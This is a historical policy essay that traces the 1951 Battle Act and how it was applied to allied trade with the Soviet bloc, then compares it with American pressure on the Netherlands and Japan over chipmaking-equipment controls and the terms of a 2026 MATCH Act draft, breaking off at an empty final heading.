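# The 1951 Battle Act as a precedent for pressing allies into chip export controls

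## How Congress tied American aid to allied export controls, 1948 to 1951

The Mutual Defense Assistance Control Act of 1951 put countries at risk of losing American aid if they knowingly let strategic goods go to the Soviet bloc. Strategic goods were arms and those civilian goods that officials judged useful enough to military power to control. The law is called the Battle Act after Laurie C. Battle of Alabama, whose House subcommittee drafted it. Congress is again considering how to make allies restrict their own companies' sales to a rival. The MATCH Act, a 2026 bill, would give allies a deadline to match American controls on chipmaking equipment.

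### Aid, trade and the first joint lists

From 1948 the United States paid for much of western Europe's recovery from the Second World War through the Marshall Plan. In 1949 American aid to western Europe came to almost $6.3 billion, while the region's combined imports and exports with eastern Europe, which Washington wanted to restrict, came to about $1.8 billion. In *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, the Office of Technology Assessment (1979), then a research office of Congress, reprinted these figures from the economist Gunnar Adler-Karlsson. By 1951 aid had fallen to about $2.9 billion, still roughly 1.6 times the trade.

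Trade with the Soviet bloc was small but hard to give up. Western countries bought coal, grain, timber and metal ores from the East and paid with textiles, machinery and food. The United States had much less at stake. *The Consultative Group* (1955), a secret Commerce Department staff study, acknowledges that the bloc had never accounted for a significant share of American trade. But several European governments depended on the bloc for materials they could not easily find elsewhere. The study also argues that Marshall Plan money had made it easier for those governments to go along with American export policy, and that it had subdued their commercial interests without removing them.

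The United States began by controlling its own exports. The National Security Council, the president's committee of senior foreign policy and defence officials, decided in December 1947 to control exports to the Soviet bloc, and the Commerce Department began licensing shipments to Europe on 1 March 1948. Congress gave these controls three purposes in the Export Control Act of 1949: to protect the domestic economy from losing scarce materials, to further foreign policy, and to watch over exports that affected national security. The president could prohibit or curtail any export from the United States, but this power did not cover goods made and sold abroad, such as a machine tool that an Italian firm built in Italy and sold to Poland.

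Congress had already made a first, narrow attempt to use aid to restrict such sales. Section 117(d) of the Foreign Assistance Act of 1948, the U.S. Congress' *Public Law 472*, required the Marshall Plan's Administrator to withhold American supplies that a participating country would use to make certain products for export to European countries outside the plan. It covered products that the United States would itself refuse, on security grounds, to license for those countries. In the Italian case, the Administrator would withhold the steel for the machine tool and leave the rest of Italy's aid alone. The duty applied only "insofar as practicable" and only to exports within Europe, so it did not cover sales to China. Under section 118 the Administrator could end all aid to a country, for instance if it broke its recovery agreement or diverted the aid, but Congress did not list trade with the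 East among the grounds.

Diplomacy did more than section 117(d) to secure allied export controls. In March 1948 the cabinet told officials to seek parallel controls from western Europe and Canada, and from August the agency distributing Marshall Plan aid raised the matter with each country through its missions. Britain and France drew up a joint list early in 1949, much shorter than the American one. In October officials from the United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands and Belgium met informally in Paris, and in November they made their gathering, the Consultative Group, permanent. Its working committee was CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. The Office of Technology Assessment and the political scientist Michael Mastanduno date CoCom's start to January 1950. The Commerce Department says that governments agreed that month to set it up and that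 it first met in February.

CoCom was not based on a treaty. The Office of Technology Assessment doubted that a written understanding had ever existed and thought members most likely had a "gentlemen's agreement" to follow licensing rules they had adopted unanimously. Members had no legal duty to take part or to obey, and the committee could not punish anyone. Its members kept three lists, for munitions, atomic energy and industrial goods. They divided the industrial list into goods they would not sell to the bloc, goods they would sell only in limited quantities, and goods whose sale they would report and whose use they would monitor. A government that wanted to sell an embargoed item asked the others for an exception, which any member could block by objecting.

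Any CoCom member could set stricter controls than the joint lists required, and the United States did. Wallerstein and Snyder point out in *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy* that American controls differed from CoCom's from the start and that the United States restricted many items alone. European firms could therefore sell the bloc some goods that American firms could not. Congress and the Truman administration came to fight over these goods more than over arms. CoCom also worked in strict confidence, partly to spare European governments trouble at home, which made it hard for the administration to show Congress what the allies had already given up.

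### The Korean War and the Kem Amendment

After the Korean War broke out in June 1950, American troops fought under a United Nations mandate while the United States continued to aid countries that traded with the communist bloc. Within three months, the Senate voted for an amendment to an appropriation bill, introduced by Senator Kenneth Wherry of Nebraska, that would have ended economic and financial aid to any country exporting to the bloc anything that might be used to produce military materiel.

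In a letter of 20 September, President Truman asked the appropriations committees to remove the amendment (Truman Library, 1950). He wrote that almost anything can be used in military production at some stage, so the amendment amounted to a nearly complete embargo between western and eastern Europe. He also warned that some countries in the Near and Far East received little American aid and relied heavily on Soviet trade. If the United States made them choose, they might have to give up the aid, and the amendment would have pushed them towards Moscow.

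Congress retreated temporarily in section 1304 of the Supplemental Appropriation Act, 1951 (U.S. Congress, 1950), which barred economic aid to a country only if the National Security Council found that the country's trade with the bloc was contrary to American security interests.

Chinese troops entered the war later that year, and by January 1951 they were threatening to drive the United Nations forces off the Korean peninsula. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Legislative History of the Committee on Foreign Relations* (1952) gives this intervention particular weight in explaining why Congress took up allied trade again. It also cites the size of the aid programme and its increasingly military character. Legislators did not want American aid to get behind the Iron Curtain by any route.

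On 9 May 1951 Senator James P. Kem of Missouri revived Wherry's proposal as a rider to another appropriation bill, and the Senate accepted it without objection the next day. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the rider, House and Senate negotiators added a power to make exceptions on 18 May, and both houses unanimously passed the bill with the amended rider on 21 May. Neither chamber's foreign affairs committee had considered the rider.

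The Kem Amendment, section 1302 of the U.S. Congress' *Public Law 45* (1951), denied economic and financial aid to any country that exported, or knowingly permitted the export of, any of the following to the Soviet bloc, including China and North Korea:

- arms and military materiel;
- goods that the secretary of defense certified "may be used" in making them;
- goods that the United States itself embargoed to the bloc for security reasons.

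The secretary had little room to keep the list short, since Congress directed the department to certify every article of that kind. Starting fifteen days after enactment, a country could receive aid only if it had certified within the previous thirty days that it had shipped none of these goods. The rule exempted military aid and applied only while American forces were fighting to carry out a Security Council decision. The National Security Council could also grant an exception for any goods, including arms, if it found this to be in the security interest of the United States. It then had to report at once to six congressional committees and review each exception every quarter.

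Truman signed the bill on 2 June because the government needed the money, but he called the rider "seriously defective" in a statement published by the Truman Library (1951). He accepted the ban on arms and atomic materials, which the western European countries had stopped shipping before the war in Korea. He objected to the restrictions on ordinary goods. Western Europe received goods from the bloc that it needed for its own defence, so he thought a sensible rule would compare what came in with what went out. He warned that ending aid to a friendly country could hurt the common defence more than it hurt the Soviet Union. He also argued that controls required cooperation rather than coercion, since no country could impose its own system on all the others.

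To show that cooperation worked, Truman said that western European governments had virtually embargoed about 90 percent of the items that Washington considered of primary strategic significance. The figure deserves some caution because it came from an administration defending its own diplomacy. It counts items, not the volume or value of the goods that still got through, and it covers only the top tier of goods, where agreement was easiest. Truman admitted that allies disagreed with Washington about which other articles mattered, and that goods were slipping through at transshipment points. Pressure had also helped produce this cooperation. The Office of Technology Assessment later judged that American economic leverage had brought CoCom into being and held it together in its early years. That leverage had been largely unspoken before 1951, when the rider turned it into a public ultimatum.

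Truman asked Congress for a replacement that would be simple to run, cut trade only where the cut made the free world safer, distinguish between important and unimportant goods, and weigh imports from the bloc and the value of the aid itself. Congress had made the penalty almost automatic, but the administration used the escape clause to suspend it before any country had to comply. On 15 June, two days before the certification rule took effect, it announced a ninety-day general exception to the amendment, along with separate determinations on the trade of Austria and Norway. The White House published further council actions under the amendment on nine dates between August and early November.

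### The Battle Act

Battle's subcommittee began hearing testimony on export control bills behind closed doors in March, two months before Kem introduced the rider, so its bill did not begin as an answer to Kem, though it became one. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the Act records that the House approved the bill unanimously on 2 August. The Senate passed it on 28 August after two days of heated debate, by 55 votes to 16, with 25 senators not voting. The bill met more opposition there than the aid programme itself, the Mutual Security Act of 1951, which the Senate passed by 61 to 5. On 26 October Truman signed the Battle Act, which repealed both section 117(d) and the Kem Amendment.

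The Act, Public Law 213 (U.S. Congress, 1951), made the official in charge of the existing military aid programme the Administrator of the system. The Administrator had thirty days to decide which items to embargo, after considering the views of the State, Defense and Commerce Departments and the Marshall Plan agency. The list was to cover arms, ammunition and implements of war; atomic energy materials; petroleum; transport materials of strategic value; and items "of primary strategic significance" used in producing arms. This last phrase replaced Kem's "may be used", which was broad enough to include cloth for uniforms. The narrower wording was much of what made the Act milder than Kem's version.

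The Battle Act required that aid-receiving governments be kept informed of the list and that the Administrator keep adjusting it in the light of "investigation and consultation". Those governments had no vote on it. The Netherlands or Denmark could block a listing in CoCom, but an American official could still list the item under the Act, and either country would then risk its aid by selling it. The Act does not mention CoCom, although Wallerstein and Snyder treat the Act as the statutory basis for American participation in it.

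Once an item had been on the list for sixty days, a country that "knowingly permits" its shipment to the bloc was to lose all military, economic and financial assistance, "upon the recommendation of the Administrator". If the first list took the full thirty days, no country could lose aid before late January 1952. The word "knowingly" protected a government whose exporters had deceived it, and an official in Washington had to start the process by recommending the cutoff. Kem's rule had required no recommendation, because a country without a fresh certificate was automatically ineligible.

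Even then the president could let the aid continue, after taking the Administrator's advice and weighing four things:

- the country's contribution to the security of the free world;
- the importance of the aid to American security;
- the strategic importance of what the country imported from the bloc;
- the adequacy of its own export controls.

Truman had said in June that the National Security Council was already considering matters much like the first three, so Congress was largely writing the administration's practice into law. The test that followed was worded more strictly than Kem's, but the judgment now belonged to the president. It required "unusual circumstances" in which ending the aid would "clearly be detrimental" to American security, while Kem's required only that an exception serve American security.

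Congress left no such choice on arms and atomic materials. A country that knowingly shipped them would lose its aid regardless of the four factors, whereas under the Kem Amendment the council could in principle have excused even a sale of rifles. The allies had already stopped selling arms to the bloc, so the stricter rule placed little burden on the administration.

Two other changes made the new law tougher than the rider. The Battle Act had no end date, whereas the Kem Amendment would have lapsed when the fighting in Korea ended. The Act also covered military aid, which the Kem Amendment did not, and which was becoming the bulk of the programme. For fiscal year 1952 Congress authorised about $6 billion in military assistance worldwide and about $1.5 billion in economic and technical assistance, by the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's figures. The Kem Amendment's penalty could have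 applied to roughly a fifth of that money, and the Battle Act's to potentially all of it. The larger threat was not necessarily more believable, since carrying it out against a NATO member would have weakened an ally's defences to punish it for strengthening the enemy.

Congress also kept its oversight provisions almost word for word. The president had to report each exception immediately, with reasons, to the same six committees, and review all exceptions every quarter with an analysis of the trade involved. The Administrator had to report at least every six months on how foreign governments were running their controls. Section 104 allowed aid that had stopped to resume only when the president determined that the country had taken adequate measures to ensure full compliance.

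Section 105 excluded from "assistance" activities meant to help the United States obtain materials it was short of. Washington could therefore keep supporting projects that supplied those materials, even in a country it was punishing. Truman had listed copper, aluminium and uranium among the materials whose production American aid was helping to expand abroad.

Title II covered goods below the embargo level that the Administrator still thought worth controlling. The United States was to negotiate a control programme for these goods with each aid recipient. Aid would end if the president determined that a country was "not effectively cooperating", or was withholding the information needed to judge this. Because the duty was to cooperate in general, a single shipment did not by itself end aid. Congress set no deadline, and the president alone decided whether a country had met the duty.

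The Act did very little about countries that received no American aid. Section 301 required the president to invite them, in groups or individually, to cooperate in controlling the same goods, but they could decline without penalty.

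## How the Battle Act was applied and whether it moved allies, 1951 to 1979

No president ended a country's aid under the Battle Act, which stayed in force until 1979. Allied governments did let embargoed goods go to the Soviet bloc, but presidents granted exceptions that allowed the aid to continue. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* leaves open whether the penalty went unused because the law had limited the trade or because senior officials wanted to avoid confronting allies.

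### Shipments and exceptions

The known shipments of embargoed goods were small. *East-West Trade Trends*, a May 1954 report to Congress from the Foreign Operations Administration, which then ran the Act, found that aid recipients knowingly let through about $15 million of embargoed goods in 1952 and 1953, the Act's first two years. None were arms or atomic materials, and only $98 worth went to China. Non-communist countries exported $2.7 billion to the bloc in those years, so the embargoed goods made up little more than half a percent of the trade. The $15 million excludes goods that traders illegally diverted on the way to a friendly country, and it counts only goods that American officials had chosen to list.

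Truman granted the first exception on 23 April 1952, after a Dutch firm shipped oil drilling equipment to Poland. He told Congress that the contract dated from August 1949, that the Polish buyer had almost finished paying, and that American experts thought the equipment would add little to the bloc's oil production (Truman Library, 1952). Italy needed an exception in June for a grinding machine sent to Rumania (separate letter, Truman Library, 1952), and Denmark needed one in July for a tanker. In December, Britain, France and Italy needed exceptions for $2.5 million of goods, including rolling mill equipment, ball bearings and locomotives.

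President Eisenhower continued to grant exceptions. He granted them to France, West Germany, Norway and Britain in August 1953, to another group of countries in March 1954, and to five western European countries in two rounds in 1955. This brought the total to at least eight rounds in a little over three years. The International Cooperation Administration's *Survey of East-West Trade in 1955* (1956) itemises the 1955 shipments. Some were trivial, such as West Germany's entry for June, a single measuring instrument worth $400.

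About 74 percent of the $15 million came from "prior commitments", which governments or firms had made before the American embargo list took effect on 24 January 1952. Truman discussed them at length in the December letter (Truman Library, 1952). Averell Harriman, the Act's Administrator, could have excused these sales by arguing that a government that had licensed a sale in 1949 had given its knowing permission then, before the Act existed. He instead applied the Act to any delivery after the effective date, so the president had to choose each time between ending aid and granting an exception.

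European governments replied that they could not decently break the contracts. The bloc had often delivered its timber, grain and coal first and was still waiting for the machinery due in exchange. Washington asked them to freeze the shipments while both sides reviewed them, and the Europeans then dropped about a quarter of the outstanding commitments. This is the clearest concession in the administration's own account, but Truman did not say what the cancelled goods were worth or whether fear of losing aid had influenced the decision.

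CoCom gave the administration another way to avoid cutting off aid. According to *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, American officials would agree to an ally's request for a CoCom exception, and the president could then cite that exception as grounds for continuing aid under the Act. The study also suggests that publicity may have deterred some sales, because the administration's reports to Congress named the countries, products and values involved.

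### The Danish tanker

The Danish case shows how the law worked when an ally refused to give way. Denmark had promised the Soviet Union tankers in a 1948 trade agreement, and a Danish shipyard signed a firm contract in 1949. Time magazine reported that the price was $3 million a ship and that the Soviet Union had supplied materials for two. The first, a 13,000-ton vessel, had passed its trials by mid-1952. Harriman's list classed such tankers as items of primary strategic significance.

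On 28 June Secretary of State Dean Acheson met the Danish foreign minister, Ole Bjørn Kraft, in London. According to Acheson's telegrams, collected in the Truman Library's *Ministerial Meetings in London, June 1952* (1952), he warned Kraft that if the tanker sailed within days, Harriman would have to end aid, and that a public announcement was "virtually certain" to follow at once. Even a short delay would give Washington time to look for an alternative.

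Kraft answered that the government had no legal means of stopping the ship and that parliament was not sitting, so it could not pass a special law. He also warned that ending aid would bring down Denmark's defence policy and hurt all of NATO. He thought other NATO members would support an exception, given how CoCom had treated prior commitments. Acheson did not reveal what the State Department would advise, but privately expected the Danes to deliver the ship around 7 July. Intelligence agencies were meanwhile studying the effects of an aid cutoff; the CIA's *Agency Views on SE-31* (1952) is dated 2 July.

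The shipyard delivered the tanker on 7 July. Truman now had to end all aid to Denmark or justify an exception. Truman's letter of 25 July, in the Truman Library (1952), takes up the considerations that Congress had written into the law:

- **Denmark's contribution to security.** Denmark controlled the exit from the Baltic, through which Soviet submarines would have to pass, and it had jurisdiction over Greenland, where the United States had air bases. It also supplied a substantial part of NATO's ground forces on the northern flank.
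- **The importance of the aid.** Denmark could not meet its NATO commitments without it.
- **Imports from the bloc.** Denmark needed coal and potash. With less American help it would have to buy more from the East, and the bloc would probably ask for more ships in return.
- **Denmark's export controls.** Truman judged them comprehensive and blamed the delivery on an old legal commitment rather than on lax enforcement.

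Truman added that a cutoff would divide the Western alliance, which was a Soviet aim. Harriman and Acheson recommended continuing the aid, as did the secretary of defense and General Matthew Ridgway, NATO's military commander, and Truman agreed.

Less than four weeks had passed since Acheson's warning. The Danish government had taken the risk and lost nothing, and other allies could learn this from a public letter. Denmark gave Washington the same answer the following year, when another tanker was due. The case is weaker evidence about new contracts, because Truman's reasoning relied partly on the age of the Danish one. An ally that signed a new one in 1953 could not have used that defence.

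### Pressure short of ending aid

Government officials already doubted that the penalty was usable. Six weeks after the Danish decision, a working group wrote in the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Report and Recommendation on Measures Short of Terminating Aid* (1952) that ending aid to a major recipient was virtually impossible without damaging that country's contribution to the common defence. A partial cut could do much the same harm. The group preferred smaller instruments, such as military purchasing contracts and export licences for American goods, and thought they would work better as rewards than as punishments.

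Agencies had already used some of these methods. The Defense Department had withheld contracts from individual European firms for dealing with the bloc. The working group could not separate the effect of such steps from that of other U.S. actions, but it suspected the effect had been slight, partly because the agencies did not coordinate and did not always tell the country concerned what they wanted.

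Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, was selling natural rubber to China. The United States held back licences for sulphur in response, and the State Department offered Ceylon American rice, economic assistance and other benefits to reduce or stop the sales. Ceylon instead signed a five-year agreement with China in December 1952 to trade rubber for rice. In 1955, according to the International Cooperation Administration, rubber still made up most of Ceylon's exports to China. The threat of ending aid was of little use because Washington was still offering Ceylon aid as an inducement. The agreement with China also gave Ceylon the rubber buyer and rice supplier it needed.

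A draft staff study of May 1955, filed with the Office of the Secretary of Defense report, drew a similar lesson. It rated inducements that gave a country another market for its goods as the most effective, and advised using pressure only as a last resort, preferably by implying a threat rather than carrying it out. It also warned that invoking the Battle Act might harm the military programme more than it helped the export controls.

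### Japan and the China differential

Japan made the most sweeping promise of any ally. During the Korean War, CoCom members adopted stricter controls on China than on the Soviet Union, a gap known as the China differential. Richard Gray's *Cold War Lessons for a Constrained America* dates this step to January 1952. The United States then wanted a separate Far Eastern organisation to run the controls. Britain, France and Canada objected in August, and the governments compromised on a China Committee within CoCom. Gray writes that Japan joined both bodies that September, but the Office of Technology Assessment dates its entry to CoCom to 1953.

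American officials worried that Japan would relax its own controls to the level the committee required. Under what Gray describes as intense pressure from Secretary of Defense Robert Lovett, the Japanese representative in Washington, Ryuji Takeuchi, agreed that Japan would follow American embargoes, including ones not yet decided. This was a large concession, since China had historically taken 18 percent of Japan's exports and supplied a quarter of its imports, by the National Security Council's estimates. But the American occupation had ended only that April, and Japan still relied on the United States for its defence and its access to other markets. This dependence went well beyond the aid that the Battle Act put at risk, so Takeuchi's promise is poor evidence that the Act itself moved Japan.

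The promise did not last long after the Korean armistice of July 1953. Japan's exports to China rose sharply in the second half of 1954 and stayed at that level through 1955. American intelligence reported in 1956 that Japan and the European allies opposed the differential, under which China faced stricter controls than the Soviet Union, while South Korea, Taiwan, South Vietnam and the Philippines wanted to keep it. In May 1957 Britain announced that it would stop applying the differential, which collapsed that year. The Joint Chiefs of Staff complained in June that allies were treating collective security as a commercial question. The United States kept its own embargo on China until 1971 but did not end aid to any country.

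*Computers for China* (Gong 2025) describes a narrower, 42-item differential that CoCom introduced in 1969 because of China's nuclear weapons tests. By then Japan was openly resisting. Its foreign ministry had told the State Department in October 1968 that stricter controls on computers for China were unacceptable, and in December 1971 it proposed abolishing the China Committee. The other members agreed a month later.

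### Shorter lists, less aid and the end of the Act

CoCom's embargo list grew quickly during the Korean War and shrank soon after. The table shows estimates of the list's length alongside American aid to western Europe and western Europe's trade with eastern Europe. All the figures come from *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, which took the aid and trade data from Adler-Karlsson.

| Year | American aid ($ billion) | Trade with eastern Europe ($ billion) | Items on CoCom's embargo list |
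|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 6.3 | 1.8 | 86 (November) |
| 1950 | 3.9 | 1.5 | no estimate |
| 1951 | 2.9 | 1.8 | 270 (November) |
| 1952 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 285 (January) |
| 1953 | 4.1 | 1.7 | no estimate |
| 1954 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 265 (March), 170 (August) |
| 1955 | 2.0 | 2.5 | no estimate |

The item counts are approximate, because CoCom never published its list and researchers pieced the counts together from national lists and interviews. They also count every item equally, whether it is a ball bearing or a tanker. But the cut of more than a third in 1954 is too large to be an artefact of the counting. A revision in 1958 cut the list further, from 181 items to 118, and it later settled at around 150.

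The United States shortened its own Battle Act list on 25 August 1954, which made the law easier for allies to comply with. British locomotive parts, for example, moved from the embargo list to the lower tier, where a single sale did not endanger aid. A Senate subcommittee held extensive hearings on the changes and reported in July 1956. By then trade was recovering. According to the International Cooperation Administration, the combined trade of CoCom's fifteen members with the bloc rose from $1.8 billion in 1954 to nearly $2.3 billion in 1955. In 1955, western Europe's total trade with the East exceeded American aid for the first time, and more than three-quarters of the remaining aid was military.

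The Act outlasted most of the aid it had been written to protect. The State Department was still reporting to Congress under it in June 1974, when it issued the twenty-sixth report in the series, *Battle Act Report, 1973* (1974). Wallerstein and Snyder recount that Congress repealed the Act in 1979 and moved the authority for multilateral controls to the Export Administration Act, the main statute on American exports. The U.S. Code chapter *Mutual Defense Assistance Control Program* dates the change to 1 October.

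### Did the threat change allied policy?

Adler-Karlsson argued in *Western Economic Warfare* (1968) that the United States had used its aid to coerce western Europe into the embargo. The aid and trade figures support the idea that it could have, since until 1955 a government choosing between the two would generally have chosen the aid.

Michael Mastanduno disputed this account in a 1988 article and in *Economic Containment* (1992). Mastanduno argued that American officials were reluctant to use aid as a weapon because a cutoff would hurt the alliance, and that the Korean War did more than the threat of a cutoff to persuade European governments to accept a broad embargo. Acheson's dealings with Denmark partly fit both accounts, since the secretary of state was willing to threaten a cutoff in private but did not want to see it carried out.

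The timing supports Mastanduno. CoCom's list had already tripled by November 1951, within weeks of Truman signing the Act and before any country could lose aid under it. The Kem Amendment and its predecessors threatened the allies' aid for part of that time, so American pressure cannot be ruled out, but the Korean War began earlier and frightened European governments directly. Changes in the list also did not match changes in aid. The list grew while aid was falling by more than half, and it shrank in 1954 although aid still exceeded trade. The end of the fighting in Korea better explains why it shrank.

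The Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1979 that growing trade with the East had eliminated whatever leverage the United States once had, yet European governments and Japan still found CoCom useful. Fear of losing aid therefore could not have kept them in it.

The absence of aid cutoffs does not settle whether the threat was empty, because there would have been none whether or not allies took it seriously. If allied officials feared a cutoff, they would have quietly refused export licences, leaving the president with no shipments to excuse. If they expected an exception every time, they would have shipped what they liked and kept their aid.

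European licensing files could show whether the threat of losing American aid deterred sales. If officials cited that threat when they refused a license, the refusal would count as deterrence, particularly for goods that the United States embargoed and CoCom did not, since CoCom's rules gave no reason to refuse those. It would also help to know whether governments approved more new contracts after the Danish exception showed how Truman would decide. The Foreign Operations Administration's figures imply that only about $4 million of the embargoed shipments in 1952 and 1953 came from new commitments, so allies did not treat exceptions as permission to sell freely. But they had agreed in CoCom to withhold many of the same goods, and the figure doesn't show whether they held back because of that agreement or because they feared losing aid.

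The Act probably helped American negotiators slightly, for instance in getting allies to reconsider old contracts, but had little effect on the overall scope of the embargo. Any threat would also have had limits. In the State Department's *Probable Economic Effects of a Severance of East-West Trade*, American intelligence analysts thought it virtually certain that some countries, perhaps many, would refuse to end all trade with the bloc short of general war.

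### Did the controls weaken the Soviet bloc?

Allied compliance would not by itself mean that the embargo hurt its targets. Trade between western and eastern Europe fell far below its pre-war level, but the Foreign Operations Administration attributed this mainly to Soviet policy. Moscow had redirected its satellites' trade towards itself and pushed them into heavy industry, which used up goods they had once exported. The countries of the European bloc did less than 10 percent of their foreign trade with one another before the war and more than 75 percent by 1953. The agency had a motive to play down the controls, since it was answering Soviet propaganda about a Western blockade, but its argument is persuasive because the controls covered only a small share of the kinds of goods that East and West had traded. The Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War* adds that the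 bloc's preference for limited trade made the controls more effective.

China faced the strictest controls. The non-communist share of its trade fell from 71 percent in 1950 to 26 percent in 1954, according to a CIA report that Gray cites. But China had also chosen to align its economy with the Soviet Union, which supported 166 industrial projects there between 1953 and 1957. Soviet help did not fully replace Western supplies, because Moscow delayed military orders and refused to assist with several plants, including a steelworks in Wuhan. The controls probably made China more dependent on this unreliable supplier. It is harder to say how much they slowed its industry, because trade totals do not separate the machines China could not buy from those it had already decided to get from Moscow.

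## American pressure on the Netherlands and Japan over chipmaking equipment, 2018 to 2026

In the 1950s Moscow could supply China with some of the machinery that Western governments withheld. China now has no such alternative for the most advanced chipmaking equipment, whose leading suppliers are American, Dutch and Japanese. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA of the United States make machines that lay down, etch and inspect the layers of a chip, and Tokyo Electron of Japan competes with the first two. ASML of the Netherlands dominates lithography, the printing of circuit patterns on silicon with light. Its main rivals, Nikon and Canon of Japan, are far behind. In an endorsement included in Senator Pete Ricketts' *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (2026), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations says chipmaking equipment is the largest Dutch export to China and the second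 largest Japanese one.

Light of a shorter wavelength can print finer patterns. The best deep ultraviolet machines use light of 193 nanometres and hold a film of water between the lens and the silicon to sharpen the image, a method called immersion. Extreme ultraviolet machines use light of 13.5 nanometres, and only ASML makes them. A chipmaker without one can still print very fine features by exposing the same layer several times on an immersion machine, but this adds steps, causes more defects and raises costs. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, used deep ultraviolet machines to make the advanced processor that Huawei put in a phone in 2023. Withholding extreme ultraviolet machines therefore hinders Chinese chipmakers without stopping them, and Washington has since asked its allies for further restrictions.

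### From one machine to a joint understanding

The American effort began with an attempt to stop ASML from selling one extreme ultraviolet machine to a Chinese customer. The Dutch government had licensed the export in 2018. Reuters reported in January 2020 that American officials had first looked for a way to block the sale themselves. American rules covered a foreign-made machine bound for China if controlled American content exceeded 25 percent of its value, but the Commerce Department found that ASML's machine was below that threshold. American officials then lobbied the Dutch government, and in July 2019 they gave Prime Minister Mark Rutte an intelligence report on what China might do with the technology. The Dutch government did not renew the licence, and ASML never delivered the machine.

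American officials could also threaten to cut off ASML's supply of American parts. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Charles Kupperman, Trump's deputy national security adviser in 2019, had told Dutch diplomats that ASML's machines could not work without American components and that the White House could restrict their export.

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department acted alone and much more broadly. It required licences to send American equipment to Chinese plants that made advanced logic or memory chips, and it barred Americans from supporting such plants without a licence. ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China. But the rules did not cover most Dutch and Japanese machines, so a Chinese plant that Lam Research could no longer supply could still order from Tokyo Electron.

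American, Dutch and Japanese officials reached an understanding in Washington in January 2023. They published no text, so outsiders can only infer the terms from the rules that each ally then made under its own law. Both allies required export licences but did not ban sales outright. Japan's requirement took effect on 23 July and covered 23 types of equipment, without naming China as the target. The Netherlands followed on 1 September with a requirement for ASML's more advanced immersion machines.

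In October 2023 Washington went further and claimed control over two older ASML immersion models bound for advanced Chinese plants, by lowering the threshold for American content from 25 percent to zero. In September 2024 the Dutch government began licensing those two models itself, which regained it the decision over their export, but only by adopting a control that Washington had already imposed.

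By then American officials also wanted the allies to stop maintaining machines that China already had. Alan Estevez, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, raised this with both governments in 2024. In July Bloomberg reported that the administration had told allies it was considering its most severe trade restrictions if ASML and Tokyo Electron kept giving China access to advanced technology. In September Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials had warned Japan of economic retaliation if it further restricted sales and servicing, and that Toyota feared losing access to critical minerals.

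Bloomberg's accounts rely largely on unnamed officials, who may have wanted the threats publicised, but they are consistent with Kupperman's account from an earlier administration. The effect of the threats is harder to establish because the Dutch and Japanese governments had their own security concerns about China and cited them to explain their rules.

### The foreign direct product rule and the 2024 exemption

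Ordinary American export controls apply to goods leaving the United States and to American goods and parts resold abroad. The foreign direct product rule extends them to goods made abroad with specified American technology, software or equipment, even if those goods contain no American parts. Washington used the rule in 2020 to stop Taiwan's TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei.

On 2 December 2024 the Commerce Department applied the rule to chipmaking equipment. A foreign-made machine of a specified type came under American jurisdiction if the seller knew it was going to China or to certain Chinese companies the department had listed. The machine also had to be a product of American technology or software, or contain a chip that was. Almost all chip production involves American tools or software, and every modern lithography or etching machine contains chips, so this technology requirement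 excluded very little.

The department then exempted equipment exported from more than thirty countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, but not South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia or Israel. A machine that Tokyo Electron shipped from Japan needed only the licence Japan required, if any, while a similar machine from a factory in Malaysia could need an American one. The exemption let the Netherlands and Japan, the two most important allied suppliers, control their own exports, although the department could withdraw it by amending a list.

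### What the MATCH Act would require

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, would in effect withdraw the exemption from any ally that did not adopt much stricter controls. The terms below come from a draft dated 27 March 2026.

The draft has two layers of control. The first applies to whole countries: China, including Hong Kong and Macau, as well as Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia. Nobody could sell them "covered" equipment, meaning machines and components that none of these countries makes in high volume at a quality comparable to the market leader's. American agencies would decide what qualified, but the list would have to include:

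- all deep ultraviolet immersion lithography machines, whatever their performance;
- cryogenic etching equipment and cobalt deposition equipment;
- tools for making through-silicon vias, the vertical connections used in stacking chips;
- everything that already needs an American licence for any destination in these countries.

Plants that foreign companies already own and operate in China would be exempt, so a South Korean chipmaker could keep equipping its existing factory there.

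The second layer would bar particular plants from receiving any item that American export rules cover or that Washington could bring under them. It covers Chinese plants making advanced chips, and every facility that SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong or the memory makers CXMT and YMTC own or have ever owned. It also covers Chinese makers of chipmaking equipment, to keep foreign components out of the machines that might replace ASML's. The draft adds companies that have a joint venture, research agreement or similar arrangement with any of these. Read literally, this would restrict another company's plants just because it had a research agreement with Huawei.

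Both layers prohibit servicing, which the draft defines as everything from installation and repair to software updates, training and remote troubleshooting. The ban would affect lithography machines that ASML has already sold lawfully. These machines need regular maintenance and spare parts, so the ban could reduce China's existing production as well as its future purchases.

The Commerce and State Departments would run the system, in coordination with the Energy and Defense Departments. The draft sets them this timetable:

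| Time after enactment | What the departments must do |
|---|---|
| At once | Open talks with allied governments whose companies make covered equipment |
| 60 days | Send Congress a list of covered equipment and plants |
| 90 days | Brief Congress on the talks, on possible incentives, and on which allies have not acted |
| 150 days | Certify that all these allies have matched the controls, or name those that have not |
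| 240 days | Do the same, if they have used the single waiver of up to 90 days |

To pass the test, an ally would need both a countrywide ban on covered equipment and a policy of refusing licences for the listed plants, or different rules with "the same practical effect". The existing Dutch controls would probably fail because they require a licence for immersion machines but do not commit the government to refusing it.

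The waiver would require the departments to certify that the delay served national security and that an allied government was taking concrete, verifiable steps towards controls at least as strict as the American ones. The secretaries of defense and energy would both have to agree. The draft has no equivalent to the Battle Act's exceptions, which a president could grant repeatedly.

If an ally failed the test, Washington would itself apply the controls to that country's equipment, either by claiming jurisdiction over the machines directly or by restricting the use of essential American components in them. ASML is exposed to the second method because its machines use light sources made in San Diego by its subsidiary Cymer. The departments could lift the controls once the ally complied, but would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally had materially weakened its rules.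 The Act would expire after five years.

### The bill's progress and the case for it

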